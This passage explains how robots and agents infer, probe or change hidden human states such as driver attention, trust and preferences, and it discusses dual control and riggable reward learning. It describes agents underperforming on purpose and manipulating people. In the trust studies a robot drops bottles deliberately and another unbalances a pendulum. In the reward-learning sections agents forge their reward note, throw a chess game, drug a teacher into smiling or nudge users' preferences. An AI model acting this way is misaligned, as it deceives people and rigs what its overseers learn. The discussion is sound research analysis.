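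The model's assumption about noise rules out persistent errors, which removes the ambiguity between drift and error. The model also has no separate β, because the size of the weights determines how consistently a mouse chooses. It therefore can't distinguish a mouse that cares less about water from one that has become more careless about reaching it.

The better predictions show that a constant reward for each location does not explain the paths. But a model with a fuller state may not need changing preferences. If the state included thirst, a constant preference could explain why a mouse drinks and then goes home, just as including the day of the week could explain why a user wants A on weekdays and B at weekends.

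Earlier choices may also explain some of the apparent change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) models an animal's decisions as depending on both its history and a reward that switches. This model described simulated and real animal behaviour better than models without history. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) replaces the smoothly changing weights of Ashwood and colleagues with a hierarchical model in which the animal has several intentions.

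Ashwood and colleagues had some evidence besides the paths, because they knew which mice were thirsty. Their method found a water map only for the thirsty mice, though only those mice had water to find. They also had plenty of data, and they say their method needs more than a hundred paths because a single decision may reveal nothing about which map currently matters. A robot that sees a pedestrian turn once has neither the outside evidence nor the data.

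## A car that probes the driver beside it

A robot can act to learn about a person instead of waiting for the person to do something revealing. Motorists who want to change lanes often edge sideways to see whether the driver in the next lane will make room. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) gave a simulated autonomous car an objective that leads it to do the same.

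The car maximises its own driving reward, not the other driver's, so it is not an assistant. But it faces the same inference problem as one, because its best move depends on something about the driver that the car cannot see.

### The hidden type and the human model

The state consists of the position, heading and speed of both cars, which the autonomous car can observe, and the driver's hidden type φ, which is either attentive or distracted. φ corresponds to θ in an assistance POMDP, and Sadigh and colleagues assume that it stays the same throughout the interaction.

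Each driver type has its own reward function, a weighted sum of features such as staying near the centre of the lane, keeping up speed and avoiding other cars. Sadigh and colleagues estimated the weights from recordings of people in a driving simulator. To create the distracted type, they manually lowered the weight on avoiding collisions. A driver looking at a phone probably minds a crash as much as anyone else but has not seen the other car, so the model represents a failure of perception as a difference in preference.

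When planning a manoeuvre, the car assumes that the driver knows the car's next few movements in advance and responds in the best way for a driver of that type. When interpreting the driver's actual response, it allows for noise with the same exponential formula as the pedestrian model. The probability of each response depends on both φ and the car's action, so the car can choose actions that make the response more informative.

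### A bonus for information

The robot arms that used QMDP never had a reason to pay for information. Sadigh and colleagues supply one by adding it to the reward:

reward = H(b) − H(b′) + λ × driving reward.

b and b′ are the car's beliefs before and after it sees the driver's response, and H is their entropy. The first two terms measure how much uncertainty the response removes, and λ sets the weight on driving well. At every time step, the car plans a short sequence of movements and carries out only the first.

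Suppose the car considers the driver equally likely to be attentive or distracted, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. If the car stays in its lane, both types of driver go straight on and it learns nothing. If it edges over, an attentive driver slows down with probability 0.9 and a distracted one with probability 0.2. The car's belief that the driver is attentive rises to 0.82 if the driver slows down and falls to 0.11 otherwise. The expected entropy after edging over is 0.60 bits, so the move earns a bonus of 0.40.

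If edging over lowers the driving reward by one unit, the car does it whenever λ is below 0.40, even if it has no reason to change lanes and could never use what it learns. The value of information would be zero in that case. Sadigh and colleagues chose λ by experiment, and they claim only that their method estimates the driver's type better, not that it solves the whole POMDP better.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, criticise the information bonus for a related reason. In their cooking task, a robot that sought information took many steps that did not suit the cook's recipe. Their own robot steers the cook towards situations in which different recipes call for different next actions, and weighs the information gained against progress on the meal. They assume that the cook does not change recipes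 partway through.

### Simulated drivers and eight real ones

Sadigh and colleagues tested three manoeuvres: edging into the driver's lane on a highway, braking in front of the driver, and inching into an intersection. They compared the probing car with a passive one that only avoided collisions and updated its belief from whatever the driver did.

The simulated drivers acted according to the car's own model of human behavior. In every scenario, the probing car formed a more accurate belief about the driver's type than the passive car, which sometimes settled on the wrong type.

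Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, watching the road in some drives and playing a game on a phone in others. Averaged over the probing and passive cars, the estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 when the driver was attentive and 0.34 when the driver was distracted. The probing car's estimates were significantly better than the passive car's in both conditions (p < 0.0001), but Sadigh and colleagues show the size of the improvement only as curves. Their analysis also includes time as a variable, so it appears to use many moments from the same drive. The tiny p-values are therefore weak evidence of how well the result would hold for other drivers.

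When the probing car learned that a driver was distracted, it returned to its own lane, braked less sharply or backed out of the intersection. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) reports that probing also made the car more efficient. The 2016 study did not test whether people accept being probed.

### What if edging over wakes the driver?

The car's movements change what the driver does, but under the model's assumptions they cannot change the driver's type. The driver's reaction to a probe can therefore only give the car information about the type the driver already had.

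In real traffic, a car that edges over may well catch a distracted driver's attention. Suppose edging over makes half of the distracted drivers look up before they react, and everything else stays the same as in the earlier example.

| | Type stays fixed | Edging over wakes half of the distracted drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who are attentive when they react | 50% | 75% |
| Drivers who slow down | 55% | 72.5% |
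| Correct belief in "attentive" if the driver slows down | 82% | 93% |
| Correct belief in "attentive" if the driver does not | 11% | 27% |
| Expected fall in entropy | 0.40 bits | 0.51 bits |

A car that assumes fixed types uses the beliefs in the first column whether or not its movement makes distracted drivers pay attention. When a driver slows down, the car puts the probability that the driver is attentive at 82 per cent. That is too low for the driver's present state and too high for the driver's state before the car moved, for which the correct probability is 62 per cent. The earlier state matters if the driver goes back to the phone a few seconds later.

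The mistake could also affect other encounters. An engineer who estimated the share of attentive drivers from their reactions to probing would get 75 per cent. A car that relied on this figure when merging without probing would meet distracted drivers twice as often as expected.

In the last row of the table, 0.19 of the 0.51 bits come from the change in the drivers, before the car has observed any reaction, because a group that is 75 per cent attentive is more predictable than an evenly split one. The bonus therefore rewards the car for making drivers more alike as well as for learning about them. Making distracted drivers attentive is good, but the car would get the same 0.19 bits by making half of the attentive drivers distracted. A designer can remove this part of the bonus, leaving the 0.32 bits that come from learning, by measuring the fall in entropy from the belief after the prediction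 step, which already includes the effect of the car's action.

The driver's attention may also change without the car causing it. The uncertainty then keeps returning, as it did with the two-option user, and the bonus gives the car a reason to keep probing the same person.

Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that φ may change over time, and that a defensive driver may become more aggressive when the car probes. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues studied such adaptation in people who interacted with a robot more than 25 times, including 20 who drove a simulated car. Methods that assumed a fixed human response worked in the first few interactions, but people then learned to avoid or ignore the robot. Sagheb and colleagues instead treat the driver's strategy as a hidden state that the robot's actions alter.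 The controller in *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026), which probes other drivers in simulated merges and intersections, still assumes that each driver's hidden characteristic stays stable during the encounter.

### Dual control

Long before autonomous cars, control theorists studied actions that both steer a system and reveal information about it. Feldbaum (1960) introduced the idea of dual control in *Dual control theory. I*. In *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974) say that a control has a dual effect if it affects both the state and the uncertainty about it. Passive and active controllers both learn from each measurement as it arrives, but an active controller also considers, before it acts, what it will learn from later measurements.

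Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information in the Control of Uncertain Systems*, illustrate the difference with a system that a controller has to keep near zero for two steps. The position x changes according to

x′ = 0.7x + b × u + 3.5 + noise,

where u is the controller's push and b, the strength of its effect, is unknown. In one version, the best estimate of b is zero, but the true value could be positive or negative. A controller that treats this estimate as exact expects a push to do nothing, so it does not push. It therefore never learns b, and its average cost is 24.10. With a first push of 1.67, the controller learns enough about b to use its second push well, and the average cost falls to 17.60.

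Uncertainty can also be a reason to push less. In a version where the best estimate of b is −0.5, a controller that treats this estimate as exact makes a first push of 5.30, at an average cost of 17.18. A large push with an uncertain effect can cause a large error, so the best first push is only 2.46, which lowers the average cost to 12.50. Bar-Shalom and Tse call this reason for pushing less "caution" and the benefit of experimenting "probing".

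Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, classify the information bonus of Sadigh and colleagues as explicit dual control, because the designer adds probing to the objective. In implicit dual control, the robot plans over its own future beliefs, as POMCoP did in the game of Cops and Robbers. It then probes only as much as the information is likely to improve its later actions, and the designer does not have to choose how much to reward each bit of information.

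Hu and Fisac compared the two approaches in simulated highway driving, with 100 runs for every setting of each planner. Both planners kept collisions low and needed about half a second of computation per step, but the planner with the bonus did consistently worse on the driving objective. The simulated driver could switch from preferring one lane to preferring the other. In one run, the implicit planner avoided a collision after a switch, while the planners that did not probe crashed. The robot's actions had no effect on the driver's preference, and Hu and Fisac leave modeling such an effect to future work.

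### A push that teaches nothing

An agent can also steer a hidden variable without learning anything from doing so. Take the preference that follows a random walk, such as how warm someone likes a room, and let the agent add a known amount u to it at each step:

θ′ = θ + u + drift,
signal = θ′ + noise.

Because the agent knows u exactly, it adds u to its estimate, and the push doesn't change the Kalman filter's variances. Suppose, as before, that the drift variance is 1, the noise variance is 2 and the agent's estimate starts with a variance of 1. After the next signal, the variance is 1 again, whether the agent pushes the preferred temperature up or down by five degrees or leaves it alone. An upward push of five degrees also raises the next signal by five degrees, so subtracting the push leaves the agent with the same evidence it would have had without pushing.

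Unlike the car in the driving model, which learned about the driver's type without changing it, the agent here changes the person's preference without learning any more about it. The result gives the agent no reason to leave the preference alone, so it will still push the person toward a different one if that would earn it more reward.

The separation depends on several features of the model. The table uses the same starting numbers and shows how changing one of these features affects the variance after the next signal.

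| What the agent's action does | Example | Variance after the next signal |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a known amount to θ | Any push | 1 |
| Makes the signal clearer | A precise question lowers the noise variance to 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Has an uncertain effect on θ | The size of the effect has a variance of 1 | 1.20 |
| Makes θ less stable | The drift variance rises to 4 | 1.43 |
| Pulls θ towards a known value | The action halves the distance to that value | 0.77 |

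The precise question lowers the variance by giving the agent better evidence. Pulling θ towards a known value also lowers the variance, because it makes the person more predictable, as waking the drivers did. A push with an uncertain effect leaves the agent less sure of θ, but the agent also learns from the next signal how strongly the person responds, which may help it later.

The separation also fails if the agent's pushes affect whether a signal arrives, for instance because the user comments on the temperature only when the room is uncomfortable. *On the Dual Effect in State-Based Scheduling of Networked Control Systems*, by Ramesh, Sandberg and colleagues, describes a dual effect of this kind in systems that schedule measurements according to the state. When past controls were removed from the scheduling rule, the controller could again treat its best estimate as exact without losing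 performance, a property known as certainty equivalence.

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974) claimed that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, certainty equivalence holds if and only if the control has no effect on the variance of the estimate. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, found an error in one direction of the proof. In their counterexample, the controller starts with a best estimate of zero, and its next useful signal shows only whether the state is positive or negative. Not pushing is best for steering, and it is also best for learning, because the signal is most informative when the two signs are equally likely. Certainty equivalence therefore holds even though a push would change how much the controller learns.

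A user who says only "too warm" or "too cold" gives this kind of signal. Suppose the agent's estimate of θ has a variance of 1 and is centred on the current room temperature, so either answer is equally likely. The answer reduces the variance to 0.36. If the agent first raises θ by two degrees and leaves the room temperature unchanged, the user will say "too cold" about 98 per cent of the time, and the expected variance after the answer is 0.87.

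## A robot that plans around a person's changing trust

Researchers have built and tested a robot that deliberately changes a hidden human state, in this case trust, whereas the agent that pushed a preferred temperature up or down was only a calculation. In *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) modelled a robot that clears a table while a person decides whether to stop it. Their *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* extends the model to robots that fail.

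The hidden state is the person's trust, meaning how capable they think the robot is. The mathematics is the same as for a preference that the robot influences, although trust is not itself a preference. Someone who comes to trust the robot still wants the same thing, a clear table and an unbroken glass.

### The table and the model

The table holds three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or steps in and moves the object themselves. The team's reward depends on what happens:

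| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The state consists of which objects are still on the table, which the robot can see, and the person's trust τ, a number from 1 to 7, which it cannot. After each object, trust moves to a new value drawn from a bell curve with mean

α_e × τ + β_e,

where e is what just happened, such as "the robot moved a bottle" or "the person took the glass".

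Chen and colleagues estimated α, β and the spread of the curve by showing videos of the robot to people recruited online. Participants chose whether to step in, and after each object they answered four questions about their trust. The extended model uses data from 222 people. Trust rose after successes, especially when it had been low, and fell after failures, especially when it had been high. When people stepped in, their trust stayed the same or fell slightly.

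The robot's evidence about trust is the person's decision to step in or not. The human model first turns trust into the person's confidence c that the robot will succeed with this particular object. The Boltzmann formula then gives the probability that the person lets the robot continue:

1 / (1 + exp(−V)), where V = c × (reward for success) + (1 − c) × (reward for failure).

For the glass, V = 12c − 9, so the person is more likely than not to step in if they think the robot has less than a 75% chance of succeeding.

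This model fitted people's choices only slightly better than one in which confidence never changes. The log-likelihoods were −153.4 and −156.4, and the better-fitting model has at least three more parameters.

Chen and colleagues solved the POMDP with SARSOP, an algorithm that computes in advance what the robot should do for the beliefs it may reach. Unlike the QMDP robot arm, this robot can therefore value an action for what it reveals about the person. The problem becomes too large to solve beyond about nine objects.

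### Why the robot starts with the bottles

Suppose the robot thinks the person is equally likely to have a confidence of 60 per cent or 90 per cent, the same for every object. The formula then gives these figures:

| Object | Lets the robot continue at 60% | Lets the robot continue at 90% | Belief in 90% if the person lets it continue | Belief in 90% if the person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
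| Bottle | 65% | 71% | 52% | 45% |
| Can | 40% | 80% | 67% | 25% |
| Glass | 14% | 86% | 86% | 14% |

Handling bottles helps the robot build trust, because even a doubtful person will usually let it try and then see it succeed. But the robot learns little about how much the person trusts it, because doubtful and confident people treat bottles almost alike. It would learn far more from the person's reaction to it handling the glass, but a doubtful person will probably take the glass away and learn nothing about the robot.

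To see how much the order matters, suppose there is one bottle and one glass, and that watching a single success raises a person's confidence from 60 to 90 per cent. The expected total reward is 2.5 if the robot starts with the bottle and 1.1 if it starts with the glass. A robot that considers only the next reward would still start with the glass if it assumed that people usually let it continue.

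### The studies with participants

Chen and colleagues compared the trust-aware planner with a myopic robot. The myopic robot took the glass first, then the can, then the bottles, while the trust-aware robot moved the bottles first and the glass last. Both robots always succeeded, so the team lost reward every time a participant stepped in. The participants did not know that the robots would always succeed.

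In the online study, 101 people watched videos of the trust-aware robot and 100 watched the myopic one. In the laboratory, 20 people worked with a real robot arm, ten in each condition, and could press a button to stop it. The robot did not receive anyone's answers about trust.

| | Online | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in reward (standard deviations) | 0.4 (p = 0.006) | 1.5 (p = 0.004) |
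| Fewer interventions on the can | 54% | 100% |
| Fewer interventions on the glass | 31% | 71% |

Average trust rose about equally in both conditions. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to early successes raising trust more. Fewer people let the myopic robot take the glass at the start, but those who did became much more trusting. The trust-aware robot's advantage therefore came from when it handled the glass, not from leaving people with more trust at the end.

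A designer could get the same order without any model of trust by telling the robot to handle the cheapest objects first. The studies did not test that rule, so they show that the order works but not that the robot needs to track trust. The 2018 paper acknowledges a related problem, which is that a robot that only maximised trust would behave much like the planner in this task. Chen and colleagues found a significant difference between the two only over thousands of simulated runs.

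They also refitted the model to the laboratory data, letting successes in the first two steps affect trust differently from later ones. The recomputed plan moves the can second instead of fourth, because an early success with the can raises trust more. They did not test this plan on people.

### Dropping bottles on purpose

Trust can also be too high. Chen and colleagues next assumed that the robot drops the glass nine times in ten. Letting it try then gives an average reward of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, so the person should always step in. The planner now starts with the glass, because people trust the robot least at the beginning and are most likely to step in then.

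They then allowed the robot to fail deliberately and cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 to 0.3. In the new plan, the robot starts with the can to test the person's trust. If the person steps in, the robot concludes that trust is already low and does not need to lower it. If the person lets it continue, the robot drops the bottles on purpose so that the person no longer trusts it and takes over when it reaches for the glass.

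Cutting the bottles' reward makes this plan much more attractive. Dropping three bottles worth 0.3 each loses at most 0.9 in reward, which is worthwhile if it makes the person about 12 percentage points more likely to save the glass. If the bottles were worth 1 each, the increase would have to be about 38 points.

No participant saw a robot do this. In 10,000 simulated runs, the plan averaged −1.33, against −1.67 for a robot that maximised trust, a difference of only a tenth of a standard deviation. The trust-maximising robot reached for the glass first, so that a wary person would take the glass away before seeing the robot fail and losing trust in it.

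The plan to drop bottles depends on treating trust as a single number. In the model, dropping a bottle makes the person less confident that the robot can handle the glass. A real person might instead conclude that the robot is bad with bottles and still let it take the glass, and would then be wrong about both. Chen and colleagues agree that trust may need to be modeled with several dimensions. They used deliberate failures because their robot arm could not speak. They also doubt that a warning would always be enough, since drivers ignore warnings about an autopilot that has worked for thousands of miles.

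### Asking for help and explaining advice

A robot can deal with low trust more honestly by asking for help. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) used a POMDP in which trust is either high or low and the robot can ask its supervisor to pick up an object by remote control. The robot earns 3 for a successful attempt, −4 for a failed one, 1 for asking for help and 0 if it is interrupted. They estimated the model from 33 people and tested it on 18 others, who each worked with two robots. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with one that ignored trust and never asked for help.

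The trust-aware robot asks for help with a difficult object unless it is at least 73 per cent sure that trust is high. It would use about the same threshold if it ignored later objects. The robot succeeds with three difficult objects in four, so an attempt that the supervisor allows brings an average reward of 1.25. Supervisors allowed 94 per cent of attempts at difficult objects when trust was high and 43 per cent when it was low. At those rates, an attempt has a higher expected reward than a request when the robot is more than about 73 per cent sure that trust is high. Planning to change trust therefore hardly altered the decision, and the robot gained mainly by estimating trust.

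Part of the gain did not require an estimate. Based on the same figures, a robot that always asked for help with difficult objects would have averaged about 76.

The study also raises a doubt about starting with easy objects. In the fitted model, success with an easy object never restored low trust, while success with a difficult one restored it 64 per cent of the time, though that figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 27 points. "Easy" here means that nothing is in the robot's way, whereas a bottle is a good first choice because dropping it does no harm, so both results may be right. In Violette, Wu and colleagues' *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), participants watched videos of a robot moving objects and bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. Successes after a failure did restore the robot's perceived reliability.

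Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, studied people receiving advice from a simulated AI assistant. Doctors accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent otherwise. The assistant then gave reasons for its advice when trust was below 5 out of 10, and reasons it might be wrong when trust was above 8. Depending on the task, the supporting reasons cut rejection of good advice by 13 to 31 per cent, and the opposing reasons cut acceptance of bad advice by 10 to 23 per cent.

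These measures give people something to think about instead of staging a failure. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried a misleading message that the AI was "thinking" when it was doing nothing extra, but it did not help. Their assistant follows fixed thresholds and does not plan ahead. It also has to ask people how much they trust it, because the researchers could not predict very high or low trust well enough from the interactions alone.

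### What justified moving trust

Chen and colleagues could tell when changing trust helped because the reward does not depend on trust. The penalty for a broken glass is 9 whether the person trusts the robot completely or not at all. They set the rewards in advance and told them to the participants, so anyone can compare two robots by their total reward, even if one leaves people more trusting.

An engineer can also check whether a person's trust in the robot is accurate. If the person expects it to succeed with the glass nine times in ten, the engineer can count how often it does.

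The level of trust that earns the most reward is not always the most accurate one. Suppose the robot succeeds with the glass 80 per cent of the time, and letting it try earns 0.6 on average. According to the human model, a person who knows the true rate lets it try 65 per cent of the time, which earns 0.39. A person who wrongly thinks the robot never fails lets it try 95 per cent of the time, which earns 0.57. Chen and colleagues describe their planner as matching trust to the robot's abilities, but maximising this reward favours overconfidence. A designer who wants people to have accurate beliefs has to make that a separate requirement.

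The robot's reward must also be one that the person shares. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019), a person and a robot keep a pendulum upright, but the robot earns an additional reward when the person is involved, so it deliberately unbalances the pendulum to make the person step in. For the same reason, a delivery robot should not be rewarded for trust itself. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) compares apologies, promises, explanations and denials after a failure. If denial kept trust highest, a robot rewarded for trust would learn to deny its faults.

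Outside the laboratory, people have their own reward tables. If the glass is an heirloom and the penalty for breaking it is 45 instead of 9, its owner will step in 86 per cent of the time even when 90 per cent confident that the robot will succeed. A person with an ordinary glass steps in just as often when 60 per cent confident. A robot that uses the standard table would mistake the owner's caution for distrust and start building trust, when it should leave the glass alone.

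Suppose the robot could also change how much the person minds a broken glass. It still drops the glass nine times in ten, but the person no longer cares, so a breakage has a reward of 0. Letting the robot try then has an expected reward of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 under the new preference and −7.8 under the old one. The glass breaks equally often in both cases, so the robot's success rate can't show which preference is correct. The designers could use the reward table to judge a change in trust, but here the robot has changed the table itself, so they first have to decide whether to use the old preference, the new one or some other standard.

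## Asking about a career or choosing it: when learning becomes influence

Designers would not have to choose between an old preference and a new one if the agent only learned what people want and never altered it. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) tried to give a mathematical definition of the difference between learning preferences and altering them. They study agents that act on a reward function while still learning it, so the agents' actions affect the evidence they learn from.

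Their main example is a child deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts whichever career that parent names. Banking is the easier career, so the child can earn 10 under the banker reward function but only 1 under the doctor reward function. A child who simply maximises the final reward would rather hear "banker". Whether asking counts as learning depends on what the child believes about the parents:

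| What the child believes | What the choice of parent changes | Type of learning process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently | The answer in some cases, but not on average | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | The career | Riggable |

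### Unriggable and uninfluenceable

Armstrong and colleagues define a "learning process" as any rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions, given everything the agent has done and observed by the end. The definition is deliberately broad and covers an agent that writes down its own reward function.

A learning process is unriggable if the agent cannot change its expected conclusion. From every point in the interaction, the following must be the same whatever policy the agent follows from then on:

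the sum over all complete histories h of P(h | policy) × (the average reward function after h).

The average is itself a reward function. For a child who is evenly split between the careers, it equals half the banker reward plus half the doctor reward.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if its conclusion depends only on facts about the environment. There must be a fixed rule P(R | μ) that gives the probability of each reward function R in each possible environment μ. The agent's conclusion must follow from this rule and its belief about the environment:

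P(R | h) = the sum over all μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

If the parents always agree, the rule is to follow what they would both say, and asking either one reveals which environment the child is in. If their answers are independent, no such rule exists. In an environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother is certain to become a banker, so the rule must assign banking to that environment. But a child who asks the father is certain to become a doctor, so the rule must also assign medicine to it.

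Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. An agent that updates by Bayes' rule can expect to become more certain about its environment, but it cannot expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. Its conclusion is a weighted average of those beliefs, so the expected conclusion stays the same.

### What a riggable learner will sacrifice

Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother reduces the reward by one unit whichever career the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. Yet asking the mother is worse under both reward functions, giving 9 instead of 10 under the banker function and 0 instead of 1 under the doctor function.

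Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never does this, and that a process is riggable exactly when some relabeling of its reward functions would make the best policy do it. So a riggable process may be harmless with its current reward functions but fail badly with others.

They fix this by making the learning process counterfactual. The designer picks a default policy, and the agent maximises the reward function it would have learned by following that policy. For example, suppose an agent is told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write the note itself. If it is instead told to maximise what the person would have written had nobody switched it on, forging the note gains it nothing, because a forged note is no evidence of what the person would have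 written.

Armstrong and colleagues compared an ordinary agent with a counterfactual one in a small grid. Money lies one step north of the start, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and an agent that asks neither parent remains evenly split between the careers. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer determines the correct career. The table gives each agent's rewards under its best policy.

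| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Reward it expects | Its reward by the mother's standard | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
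| Always the same | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother will say, but its rule counts only answers it has heard, so it makes a pointless trip to ask her. In the second, it knows that both parents would say "doctor" and avoids them, because its rule counts the money at half its value until it hears an answer.

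The loss in the third case comes from the choice of default policy. If that policy led the agent to the father, his answer would be the standard and the ordinary agent would have acted correctly. The repair prevents the agent from choosing whose answer counts, so the designer has to choose instead.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the agent must be able to predict what would have happened under the default. The agent may also ignore a user's real correction if the user would not have made it in the imagined history. So if a good recommendation leads a listener to love jazz, a counterfactual music service might keep treating them as someone who doesn't.

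Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Designers who want an unriggable process must therefore decide a great deal in advance.

### Unriggable processes that still go wrong

An agent with an unriggable learning process can still manipulate what it learns. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can take an action that swaps the rewards, so that it wants its opponent to win. The chance that it ends up wanting White to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps the rewards, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

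The process would become riggable if the agent could also swap the rewards after the toss, when it would know which reward it was giving up. In an unriggable process, the agent's actions cannot change the expected conclusion at any point.

Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse to the earlier implication. For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected conclusions, and so the same best behaviour, provided that the model includes enough possible environments. For the child with independent parents, the substitute rule assigns

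1.5 × the banker reward − 0.5 × the doctor reward

if both parents would say "banker", and half of each reward if they would disagree. When one parent says "banker", these two possibilities are equally likely and average out to the pure banker reward.

In the chess example, the same construction adds environments in which swapping the rewards would change how the coin lands. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, notes that some of these environments may be impossible. The agent still swaps the rewards and loses on purpose, so a learning process can be described as uninfluenceable and still lead to unacceptable behaviour.

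The post also shows that a proper learning process can learn about the wrong thing. Suppose an agent wants to know whether people prefer cake or death, and can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. If it asks a guard at random and treats the answer as the truth, it is following a proper learning process, even though the guard may be lying. If it first works out which guard is truthful, it can also predict the answer, and may avoid asking or force the guard to give a more convenient one.

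A reader's comment below the post raises a different objection. Suppose the reward function is fixed from the start and rewards the agent when its human teacher smiles. The process is unriggable because the agent has nothing to learn, but the agent may still drug the teacher to produce smiles. The same problem arises in an assistance POMDP that scores each step by the person's current preference, because the scoring rule is fixed but θ can change. A designer who wants to detect this has to apply the test to the agent's conclusions about θ as well as to the rule that converts θ into reward.

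### A question and a nudge with the same score

An agent can perform equally well by learning a user's preference or by changing it, as the two-option example shows. Suppose the agent thinks the user is equally likely to want A or B. It can ask a question that the user answers correctly with probability 0.8, or it can give a nudge that turns someone who wants B into someone who wants A with probability 0.6. It then serves whichever option it thinks the user is more likely to want. In both cases, the user gets the option they want at that point with probability 0.8.

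| Action | Belief in A afterwards | Served correctly | Remaining uncertainty | Average belief in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 50% | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| Question | 0.8 or 0.2, equally likely | 80% | 0.72 bits | 0.5 |
| Nudge | 0.8 | 80% | 0.72 bits | 0.8 |

After the nudge, 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 of users want A, so the agent is right 80 per cent of the time without learning anything about the individual user. A designer who looked only at satisfied users, or at the fall in uncertainty, could not tell the two actions apart, although only the nudge changes the average belief.

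This test depends on the agent's model. If the agent believes that preferences never change and that the nudge does nothing, its learning is uninfluenceable within that model. Yet if it nudges the user before asking the question, it will get the answer "A" 68 per cent of the time instead of 50, and its average belief that the user prefers A will rise to 0.61. It treats the effect of its own nudge as evidence of what the user always wanted. Everitt and Hutter warn of this weakness in agents that infer a fixed preference from feedback. The designer must supply the human model, and the usual Boltzmann model does not cover feedback that the agent has tampered with.

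A question may also influence the person answering it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which people compared paths across a game board. The researchers varied the question's wording to try to make people's choices fit a particular mathematical model of preference. The wording significantly influenced the choices, but in this experiment not towards the intended model. This result leaves open whether the wording changed what people wanted or only how they answered.

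### Drift and the need for a comparison

When preferences drift, the average belief changes even if the agent does nothing. In the earlier example, the chance of a switch lowered the belief in A from 0.80 to 0.74. Comparing the average before and after would therefore make an agent that only waited look as if it had influenced the user.

The same comparison can miss real influence. Suppose that after the drift, the agent gives a weak nudge that leads 23 per cent of the users who now want B to switch to A. The average returns to its starting value, 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.23 ≈ 0.80, even though more users would want B without the nudge.

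The right comparison is between policies at the same moment. At the next step, waiting and asking both give an average belief of 0.74, while the weak nudge gives 0.80. Each user experiences only one of these actions, so the comparison requires a causal model of what would have happened under the others.

Records of past behaviour may not be enough to learn that model. For example, a menu app might promote soup only on cold days, when 80 per cent of its users want soup with or without the promotion. On other days 50 per cent do. The records would look the same if the weather made no difference and the promotion persuaded 60 per cent of the users who would not otherwise want soup. The designer could distinguish the two cases by deciding at random each day whether to promote soup, but would otherwise have to assume which is true. This problem does not arise in the game of Ananthakrishnan and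 colleagues, because every policy there faces the same sequence of preferences.

### Dividing the credit between learning and influence

Even with a complete causal model, we cannot always tell how much an agent gained from learning and how much from influence. Suppose the agent nudges users, turning 20 per cent of B-users into A-users, and then asks its question. After the nudge, 60 per cent of users want A. The agent serves whatever the user asks for, so it is right 80 per cent of the time, up from 50.

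If we count the question first, it accounts for the whole gain of 0.3, because asking alone would have raised success to 0.8, and the nudge adds nothing. If we count the nudge first, it accounts for 0.1 by raising success from 0.5 to 0.6, and the question accounts for the remaining 0.2. Averaging the two orders gives 0.25 for information and 0.05 for influence, but averaging is a convention for dividing the credit, and the model gives no reason to prefer it.

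The first way of counting also records no contribution from the nudge, even though one user in ten now wants something different because of it.

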